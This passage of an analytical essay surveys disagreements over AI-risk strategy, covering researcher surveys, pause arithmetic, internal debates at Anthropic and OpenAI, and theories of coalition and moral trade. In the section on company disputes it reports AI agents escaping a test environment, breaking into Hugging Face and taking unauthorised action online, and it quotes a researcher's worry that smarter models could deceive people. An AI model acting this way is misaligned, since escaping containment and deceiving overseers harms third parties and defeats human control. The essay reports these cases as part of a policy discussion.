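Nine of the 17 complained that the field relied too much on abstract argument, and four of them extended the complaint to its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that past projects based only on theory had not worked well and that the current ones would not either. Hubinger defended the older work, arguing that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought that once they had such models, the best work was all empirical. His research priorities could change without a change in his view of the danger, because experiments had become more tractable.

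There is still a case for theory, because experiments on today's models may not show what smarter ones will do. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment. He says smarter machines will face situations less and less like those in their training, and people may be unable to predict how they will act. He says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how AI generalises from its training and probably cannot develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves. A theorist could accept his account of the problem but conclude that companies should stop building smarter machines until someone has the theory.

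### Handing the problem to AI

OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Pachocki writes that the company has chosen not to focus on improving its models at mathematical research because automated alignment research is more urgent.

For this plan to work, AI systems must become useful for alignment research before they become too dangerous to trust. According to OpenAI figures that Fortune (2026) reported in September, when the company's agents succeeded at tasks that took them four to eight hours, they needed human help at least once in more than half of cases. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the work that researchers gave them. These limits may not last long, because AI is improving quickly.

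A more lasting objection is that people may be unable to check the results. One researcher quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) says that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Someone can therefore believe that AI will soon be a brilliant alignment researcher and still oppose the plan, because a solution from a possibly misaligned system is useful only if people can tell whether it is right.

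The plan also requires companies to keep building more capable systems. Pachocki points out that past progress on alignment mostly came alongside general progress in AI, so he doesn't think the two are easy to separate. But he also wants companies to slow down and governments to coordinate, and he says the best approach he can see combines both.

### Whether governments can act

Seven of the FAR AI interviewees stressed regulation, and two said they were not enthusiastic about it. The most common proposal was to require safety tests before a company could deploy a new model. Three thought the field had underestimated public outreach and policy. For years, many people in AI safety considered governance futile and hoped to solve the technical problem themselves, then persuade whoever built the first powerful AI to use their solution. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to distrust of governments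 and doubt that countries could coordinate. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Opinion has since shifted considerably, at least among attendees of the 2026 summit, who put advocacy and policy well above technical research.

Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding a good alignment strategy quickly. He favoured research on questions such as how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model. He admitted that regulation could backfire by slowing careful countries and letting a reckless one build powerful AI first.

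Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. They are deeply pessimistic about what today's researchers can achieve but quite optimistic about what governments can enforce. Someone who shared their pessimism about researchers but not their optimism about governments would have less reason to campaign for a ban.

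Three interviewees thought calling for a pause was a mistake. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, drive research underground, and make a sudden jump in AI's abilities more likely when the pause ended. Alex Turner would have preferred slower progress, but he considered the proposals a panicked response to technical threats he found baseless. Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, so she and Cottier disagreed about the size of the danger as well as the remedy.

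### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, surveyed specialists to find out which technical research they consider most promising. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 replied. The survey covered 105 research areas, but respondents were asked to rate only those they knew well, about ten each on average.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The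 table shows a selection.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
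| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| Embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside neural networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Evaluations did best, with six of the top ten areas about improving tests for dangerous abilities. Traditional machine learning theory was at the bottom. Several security areas, such as access control, scored high on importance but low on tractability, so they may need more than $10 million or more than two years.

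The experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures, where the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.7 points on a scale only four points wide. It was about 1.6 for the analysis of features and circuits, but only about 0.7 for validating and applying interpretability methods. So they agreed that interpretability was worth applying but were split over the basic research behind it. Some must have thought the work on circuits vital and others nearly useless, which means the average rating of 3.43 does not show that most found it moderately important.

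Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, it would have dropped to third. Respondents also rated their own fields, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

The definitions also favour some of the beliefs behind the agendas over others. With a two-year limit, theory that might prove useful in fifteen years gets little credit, even from a respondent who expects to have that long. The threshold of 100 deaths, like the top level of harm in the Delphi study, does not distinguish a takeover from much smaller disasters. The survey left out governance, and research on preventing AI from concentrating power got no score because fewer than three people rated it. The survey can help someone who has already decided to fund technical research that produces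 results quickly, but not someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for a halt instead.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked more than 20 experts to name the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. It published the two rankings separately, so readers can more easily see which problems are serious but expensive to work on.

### What people thought their colleagues wanted

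In 2024, AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It asked both groups which work they found promising and what they thought others in their community would say.

The alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical methods of making models behave better. They were less keen on having AI solve the alignment problem, and least keen on theory. They correctly expected their colleagues to rank these approaches in the same order.

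The effective altruists expected their community to find AI risk and other existential risks the most promising causes, but its members preferred global health, animal welfare, and research on which causes to support. They predicted that AI risk would average 4.43 on a five-point scale, but it averaged 3.84. Their predictions were closer to how large donors spent their money than to what members believed, so they may have inferred members' opinions from funding.

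The alignment researchers were less accurate about the beliefs behind one another's agendas. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw progress in AI's abilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, but most did not hold that view. People can therefore know which projects their colleagues support but misjudge their reasons.

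The alignment researchers generally doubted that current research would solve alignment in time, and more than 60% of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Many people who did technical work therefore also wanted a slowdown.

AE Studio found its respondents through posts on two online forums. One reader suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and 18% helped lead an organisation. But the survey is more than two years old, and many of these researchers have probably changed their minds about when powerful AI will arrive.

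### How much safety should a year's delay buy?

People who agree on all four questions of fact may still disagree about a pause because they disagree about whose lives count. Bostrom's paper examines the case for a pause for someone who cares only about people alive today.

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or soon put an end to most deaths. A year's delay then costs the lives of the 0.75% who die while waiting. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone when launched now, and y is the chance after another year of safety research, a launch now saves a share 1 − x of present people. A launch next year saves 0.9925 × (1 − y). Waiting is better if

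x − y > 0.0076 × (1 − x)

When the risk of catastrophe is low, a year of delay has to reduce it by about three quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile. When the risk is 50%, a reduction of about 0.4 points is enough, because an immediate launch would have killed half of the people who die during the delay.

Someone who counts future generations needs a far smaller reduction in AI risk to justify a delay. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point would outweigh the 62 million deaths. The other dangers humanity faces during the delay then matter more than those deaths. For example, an engineered pandemic could strike while humanity waits for an AI that might have prevented it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared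 with all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the other dangers add up to a 0.05% chance of extinction each year. A year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by up to about 0.05 percentage points, roughly a fifteenth of what the first person requires.

The table compares a launch now with a launch after a ten-year pause, using the same figures.

| Effect of the pause on the risk from AI | Share of people alive now who are saved | Chance that humanity survives |
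|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 25% | Rises from 50% to 69% | Rises from 50% to 75% |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | Falls from 90% to 88% | Rises from 90% to 95% |

In the first row, both people would support the pause. In the second, the person who counts only present lives would oppose it, although both believe it would halve the risk. People who think the danger is very high can therefore agree on a long pause even if they disagree about population ethics.

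Bostrom reaches more extreme conclusions when the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching then increases life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would be about 33%. When he allows for delay, the best wait is usually no more than a few years, and it is short both when safety research advances very quickly and when it hardly advances. He often favours developing superintelligence fast and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

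He does not claim that only present people matter, and leaves the other view for later work. But in *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take the results literally. He objects that many people alive today care about future generations, and that few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

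Delay would also lead to fewer additional deaths if superintelligence took decades to cure ageing, or if weaker AI systems saved many lives during the pause. A long pause would lead to more additional deaths than my table shows, because the table assumes a constant death rate and today's population will grow older.

The calculation assumes that waiting makes AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its available computing power keeps growing. During the pause, people remain exposed to whatever danger its existing model poses. Afterwards, the laboratory catches up quickly and spends less time at each of the more dangerous stages. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 units of risk during the wait and saves 0.201 units later. The same pause does more harm than good if it begins after about month 13, because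 the existing model is dangerous by then. The result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger of each step. If the danger rises faster, the rush to catch up could make even an early pause harmful.

### The dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI

These disagreements now divide staff at the leading companies. In August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused some development work. Anthropic also halted some training after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

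By November, many employees at both companies no longer believed that anyone could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and still others wanted to stop training new ones.

Each position depends on a different belief about where the danger comes from. Fixing the models makes sense if alignment is difficult but possible in the time available. Withholding them makes sense if most of the danger comes from outside users and the companies can control what happens inside. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against this view, since the models responsible were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding models would also leave a few companies in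 control of the most powerful AI, which should worry anyone who fears a human takeover. Stopping makes sense if training itself is dangerous, or if nobody will find a fix soon enough. However, it protects the world only if competitors stop too.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

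Someone who counts only present lives would accept each 14-day wait if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.03 percentage points, even if it delayed superintelligence by the full 14 days. Employees who want to stop training are unlikely to object to the wait itself, but they have little reason to think two weeks is enough.

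## How can groups with different priorities still cooperate?

If one Anthropic employee wants the company to stop training new models and another wants it to keep training them while fixing the problems, they cannot both get their way. Most groups concerned about AI catastrophe are in less direct conflict and can divide the work, support the same measure for different reasons, agree on lasting principles, or trade favours. Which of these makes sense depends on how much each group gains or loses from the other's work, and on whether there is a project both would like to fund.

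### Two groups and a shared project

Suppose two groups have equal budgets, and each has a favourite project that is worth 10 to that group and 1 to the other. If each group funds its own favourite, each gets 11. They could instead put both budgets into a shared project. If each budget spent on it is worth 8 to each group, each gets 16, so they should cooperate. If it is worth only 5, each gets 10, so they should fund their own favourites. The shared project is better for both groups when each budget spent on it is worth more than 5.5 to each of them.

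Now suppose that each group's favourite project sets the other group back by 6. If the groups act separately, each ends up with 4. They do better if both work on a shared project, even one worth only 3, because each then gets 6.

| What each favourite is worth to the other group | Each group's total if they act separately | Value above which a shared project is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5.5 |
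| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| −6 | 4 | 2 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 |

Groups gain most from cooperating when one group's favourite projects harm the other's goals, or when there are good projects that both value. If two groups disagree a lot, good compromises are rarer when the value of projects is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects are worth far more than the rest. The groups don't have to agree on a common unit of value, because each compares only the total value it expects, by its own measure, with and without cooperation.

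The example also shows how cooperation can fail. When the shared project is worth 8, a group that secretly funds its own favourite while the other keeps its promise gets 18, and the honest group gets 9. Each group does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, each gets 11 instead of 16, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the case where the favourites do harm and the shared project is worth 3, a group that cheats alone gets 13 instead of 6, and the honest group gets −3.

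### Working separately without doing harm

Division of labour means groups pursue different projects and avoid undermining one another. It needs little trust, since nobody has to fund anything they consider second best. It also lets people specialise, so campaigners don't have to learn to reverse-engineer neural networks. In the first row of the table, division of labour is the right choice if no shared project is worth more than 5.5.

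Groups can gain from cooperating even when their favourite projects harm each other, if each has a milder option. Suppose each could replace its harmful favourite with a project worth 8 to itself and nothing to the other. If both switch, each gets 8 instead of 4, and more than the 6 each would get from the shared project worth 3. Making space settlement less cruel instead of opposing it, as Tomasik advises, is one such option.

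Groups that work separately still need to know roughly what the others are doing. Otherwise, each may neglect a problem because it assumes another is handling it. They also compete for the same donors, recruits and political attention, and may damage one another if they quarrel in public. A politician who hears experts attack each other has an easy excuse to ignore them all. Two cases support this, though they prove little. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued publicly about what nanotechnology could do. The dispute left the public with a caricature of the field, and its researchers may have lost a chance to influence policy. By contrast, scientists who united against missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

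### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Judges who disagree about a principle can often agree on how to decide a case. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), a work of legal theory, describes how they settle on a result and a narrow reason for it, and say no more about fundamental principles than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this helps keep society stable and lets people with different beliefs show each other respect.

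In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein suggests that such agreements play a large part in democratic debate as well as in the courts. The first lecture opens with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary aims.

Some scholars of AI policy want to use incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support the same measures for different reasons, to unite those who worry mainly about present harms with those who worry mainly about more advanced AI. They think such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute will not end soon but a decision cannot wait. The table lists some of the measures they have in mind and the reasons each side might have for supporting them.

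| Measure | Reason for someone focused on present harms | Reason for someone focused on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in publishing AI research that people could misuse | Criminals and propagandists might use it | A habit of open publication could later spread far more dangerous systems |
| Limits on AI surveillance and manipulation | They threaten privacy and personal freedom | They could help a regime lock in its rule |
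| Protection of public debate from AI disinformation | Voters need reliable information | A confused society will handle later dangers badly |

These agreements can break down unexpectedly, because people who never discussed their reasons do not know when they will stop agreeing. For example, both sides might support restrictions on publishing today's research, then split when someone proposes to publish a method for making advanced AI safer. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, someone has to judge that the matter is urgent and the dispute intractable, and people may disagree about that.

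An agreement may also be too vague to guide anyone. Many organisations have endorsed "responsible AI" without agreeing on what a company must do. A scheme that certifies products that pass specified tests is more useful, because people who sign up know what they have accepted.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. People need to agree on abstractions to write a constitution, and on practices to live under it. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was also an agreement on an abstraction, since it mentioned no strategy. Courts can later decide what a constitution's abstractions require, but a coalition usually has nobody with that authority, so its members may each go on believing that the agreement supports their own plan.

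### Agreement that survives a change in power

One side may also abandon an agreement on a single measure as soon as it can get its way without the other. The American political philosopher John Rawls wanted something more durable for democracies, whose citizens will always disagree about religion and morality. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argues that only an oppressive state could make everyone share one complete moral doctrine. He hoped that citizens could instead agree on principles of justice for their main political and economic institutions, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs.

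His main example has three groups of citizens. The first supports principles that protect basic liberties because its religion teaches toleration, and the second because it accepts a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third thinks the political values expressed by the principles normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them, and it does not derive the principles from any wider doctrine. All three groups support the principles for their own sake.

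Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement like a treaty between hostile states, which each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. To tell the two apart, he asks whether a group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would both have failed this test. Each side believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so they could accept toleration only while neither was strong enough to end it.

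Suppose several groups support a rule against using AI to seize power. Some may support it only because they fear their rivals, and would drop it if they controlled the most powerful AI themselves. Others think nobody should have that much power, so they would keep the rule even then. Only the second kind of support passes Rawls's test. The first kind is especially dangerous for a rule like this, because a group that broke the rule once and locked in its power could prevent anyone from restoring the rule.

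A modus vivendi can grow into something better because most people's moral and religious beliefs are loose enough to fit many political arrangements. Rawls suggests that people may first accept toleration reluctantly, then see its benefits, learn to trust those who return it, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. But he expected this to take generations. If powerful AI arrives within a decade, groups that distrust each other now will probably have to cooperate before that happens.

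Some people may never join an overlapping consensus. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could reliably support one, since they might favour restricting some people's liberty whenever this increased total welfare. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, describes a broader objection from the philosopher John Gray, who thinks hoping for a consensus on justice is an illusion. Gray argues that people's values conflict over justice as well as over the good life, and that Rawls accounted only for the conflict over the good life.

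Even a shared wish to prevent AI catastrophe may be more of a practical compromise between people with different goals than it looks. A contributor to *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to keep recognisably human values with people who hope for successors radically different from us. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

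### Trading across moral views

People who cannot find a project they both like may still be able to trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, while her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. If Paul agrees, several hundred more dollars a year go to the poor in return for a slight inconvenience to him, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest cost.

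Even opponents can trade. Ord's second pair, Rebecca and Christopher, plan to give $1,000 each to charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate. If the donations would cancel out, both would rather send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. This is the last row of the earlier table, where each side gets nothing if they act separately.

The deal can work even if each of them thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Without a deal, Rebecca would then expect Christopher's $1,000 to undo only $500 of hers, leaving a net benefit worth $500 to her cause. With the deal, $2,000 goes to Oxfam. She should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own side, and the same is true for Christopher.

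Unequal budgets limit how much opposing spending people can cancel. If Christopher planned to give $10,000, the two could redirect only $1,000 each, and he would still give $9,000 to his cause. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety has a tiny budget compared with those of the large technology companies. Even if all the companies' lobbying money in 2025 had opposed the centre's aims, a dollar-for-dollar deal would have removed less than 0.3% of it and left the centre with no money for lobbying.

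Trade can also help people cooperate when they disagree over which of two projects to work on. Ord describes two people who plan to spend an afternoon on separate projects but would achieve more by working together on one. Working alone, each would get 10 units of value. If they work together, the person whose project they choose gets 20 and the other gets only 8, so neither wants to help with the other's project. But if they toss a coin to choose, each gets 14 on average, and if they can repeat the arrangement, they can take turns. The person whose project they choose could also compensate the other by moving some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. Ord thinks such payments usually work better than a coin toss. Two research organisations that each want help with their own study could make the same kinds of deal.

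A trade that satisfies both parties may still be bad by the standards of people outside it. Ord expects outsiders to benefit more often than they lose, at least if people of all moral views take part. But future generations and animals cannot take part, so their interests count only if someone else bargains for them.

### Which moral views can share a future

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies moral trade to the distant future. It asks whether a minority who wanted the future to be as good as possible could get that by bargaining with everyone else. The prospects are best when two views are "resource-compatible", meaning that the same pool of resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the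 other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Groups can also create what Forethought calls "hybrid goods", which satisfy more than one group's values. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Alignment methods that let people correct mistakes are a similar example from current work, because they appeal both to people who fear extinction and to people who fear extreme suffering.

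Trade helps much less when each side wants as much as possible of something and has exact requirements for it. If every extra galaxy is worth as much to a group as the last, and the best use of a galaxy on one view is nearly worthless on the other, each side does about as well keeping its own share as trading. Groups with similar values don't necessarily gain more from trading with each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but follow different gods. No act of worship can satisfy both, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Similarly, two classical utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of pleasure may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a nature lover.

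MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the essay's arguments about trade and about whether people's values might converge.

The essay also gives a reason to bargain early. Many people today have needs that others could meet with a modest amount of money. Once everyone is very rich, people may want ever more of things that are hard to share.

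### What blocks these deals

Often nobody can enforce a deal. Ord points out that Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. She could give him a reason to be honest by making the deal open-ended, so that each of them keeps benefiting only while both comply. They could also put money in escrow with a third party, and whoever breaks the deal would lose it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, but that doesn't help groups that want to bargain before such AI exists.

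It is even harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gets nothing for her money, and no contract can prevent this. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for short deals between friends, or between people known for their honesty. It should therefore be smaller for two donors who agree to fund each other's causes for one year than for twenty.

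A related problem affects donations to a charity that both sides like. As *Counterfactual Trust* explains, a gift to a charity brings it closer to the point where it can't use more money, which frees some of its other donors to give elsewhere. Rebecca's gift to Oxfam might therefore lead another Oxfam supporter to give to gun control.

Groups may also misstate their values to get a better deal. For example, the two groups that get 11 each by acting separately might have a choice between two shared projects. The first is worth 8 to group A and 6 to group B, and the second is worth 6 to A and 8 to B. Either would benefit both groups, since even the less favoured group would get 12. But A could claim that the second project is worth only 5 to it, which would make its refusal seem reasonable and push B towards the first. If B makes the same claim about the first, they will reject both projects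 and stay at 11.

Some people may create a problem so that others will offer them something to stop. Ord's example is someone who starts eating meat hoping that vegetarians will offer him a deal. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse. Forethought is more worried about deliberate threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants, and he will probably think the world would have been better without her whether or not he gives in.

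Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose that 1% of future resources go into carrying out threats and the rest do good. For someone who thinks a unit of suffering is 100 times as important as a unit of happiness, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. This gives suffering-focused people a strong reason to want not only opportunities for trade but also rules against threats.

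When one side has much more power, it may see little reason to compromise. Suppose group A has nine units of budget and group B has one. Each unit spent on a group's favourite project is worth 10 to that group and 1 to the other, while each unit spent on a shared project is worth 8 to both. If they act separately, A gets 91 and B gets 19. If they pooled everything, each would get 80, so A would refuse. But if each contributed one unit to the shared project and A spent the rest on its favourite, A would get 96 and B would get 24. Matched contributions can therefore benefit both sides even when pooling everything would not. They don't help if the stronger side can ban what the weaker one values, which Forethought warns could happen under majority rule as well as under a dictator.

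Some people believe that one issue outweighs all others. If both groups valued their favourites at 1,000 instead of 10, a shared project would have to be worth more than 500.5 to each of them. Rawls considered people who think a question is important enough to justify civil war, perhaps because salvation depends on it. He thought others might have to say openly that they disagree. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will soon kill everyone may feel the same way about any agreement that allows companies to keep building it. Such a person can still be a good trading partner on other matters, because they should be willing to give up almost anything else for a small gain on the issue they care about.

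### When good intentions lead to hostility

People may fail to make a deal that would benefit both sides simply because they dislike each other. Those who devote their careers to helping others often build their friendships, plans and identity around their moral views, so they can easily take disagreement about values as a personal attack. They may then ignore the other side's good arguments, or fail to work together on aims they already share, such as those on Baumann's list.

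The anthropologist Clark Barrett and his colleagues studied moral judgements in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. No group of participants thought a harmful act was more excusable when the person who did it had different moral beliefs. On average, participants judged such an act more harshly than ordinary deliberate harm. But the study used only one such belief, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy. People might be much more forgiving of a donor who chose the wrong charity.

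Other research in psychology suggests that people react emotionally to political and moral groups before they have time to think, and that these reactions favour their own side. People also tend to divide others into rival teams, and may care more about showing loyalty than about finding the truth. People in AI safety can try to limit these reactions by assuming that those who disagree with them sincerely want to help, reminding themselves of the aims they share, and distrusting their first impressions of a rival group. It may also help to admit that conversations about priorities are hard, because each person's life's work can seem to be at stake.

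Friendliness between groups can also lead people to work against their own values. Some effective altruists who care mainly about suffering help the movement grow because they like and admire its members, even though they have some reason to fear that its work will increase suffering in the far future. One of them thought this friendliness was good on the whole and better than more fighting, but he advised people to check occasionally that getting along with everyone else wasn't doing great harm to their own values.

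## What has happened when coalitions were tried?

Coalitions against AI risk have mostly formed around a short text to sign or a bill to support. In general, the greater the demands in a text, the fewer people with direct control over AI signed it.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the worst dangers, and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared that concern.

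By that standard the statement did well, because extinction became harder to dismiss as an outsider's worry once the people building the most powerful systems had signed. But the signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, who should reduce the risk, or whether companies should slow down, so a chief executive could sign and keep building larger models. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had circulated a letter with a specific demand, a six-month halt to AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

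Most of the American public also agreed with the CAIS statement, and those who did not often objected to something other than its forecast. A Rethink Priorities poll found 59% in favour and 26% against. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the same organisation later asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, then sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
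|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |

(A person could give more than one reason. The last column multiplies the middle one by 31%.)

About one person in nine rejected the sentence because of where it placed AI among other problems, and only about one in fourteen because they did not expect AI to cause extinction. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Many mentioned climate change. Some people evidently read "alongside" as a ranking. Rethink Priorities points out that the comparison could mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, roughly in the same class, or merely somewhere on the list. Someone who rejected the first reading might still want strict rules for AI.

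Agreement with the sentence can also hide large differences of opinion. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the talk. Beforehand, 93% agreed with the 2023 sentence, although 43% put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment below 40%. Afterward, the median estimate of that chance had risen from around 50% to around 70%, while agreement with the sentence had risen only to 96%. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, so the percentages are weak evidence about anyone else. But people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 90% can both sign the sentence, and they may want very different things from a government.

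### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more on 22 October 2025. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement also required strong public support before the prohibition could be lifted.

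Hinton and Bengio signed again. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Other signatories included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry, Kate Bush and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and later more than 134,000. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of the three companies that had backed the 2023 sentence had not signed at the launch.

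This coalition was an incompletely theorised agreement, since Bannon and Rice did not need the same reason to sign. The agreement was more specific than the 2023 sentence, but its two conditions left much open. Nobody specified who would decide that a scientific consensus existed, or how close to superintelligence a company could get before the prohibition applied. Someone who expects the consensus within five years could sign alongside someone who thinks it will never come, but they would disagree once the first scientists announced that they knew how to build superintelligence safely.

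The United States has not adopted a prohibition, but part of the alliance held together. In September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, from opposite ends of American politics, both spoke at a conference the institute held in Washington, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) wrote that AI was disrupting traditional alliances and putting new pressure on Washington to act.

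*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by then the leaders of all the major AI companies had also called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". The earlier statement may have helped make a slowdown respectable, but the break-in at Hugging Face in August is a likelier reason for the companies' change of tone.

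### Laws that count a catastrophe from 50 casualties

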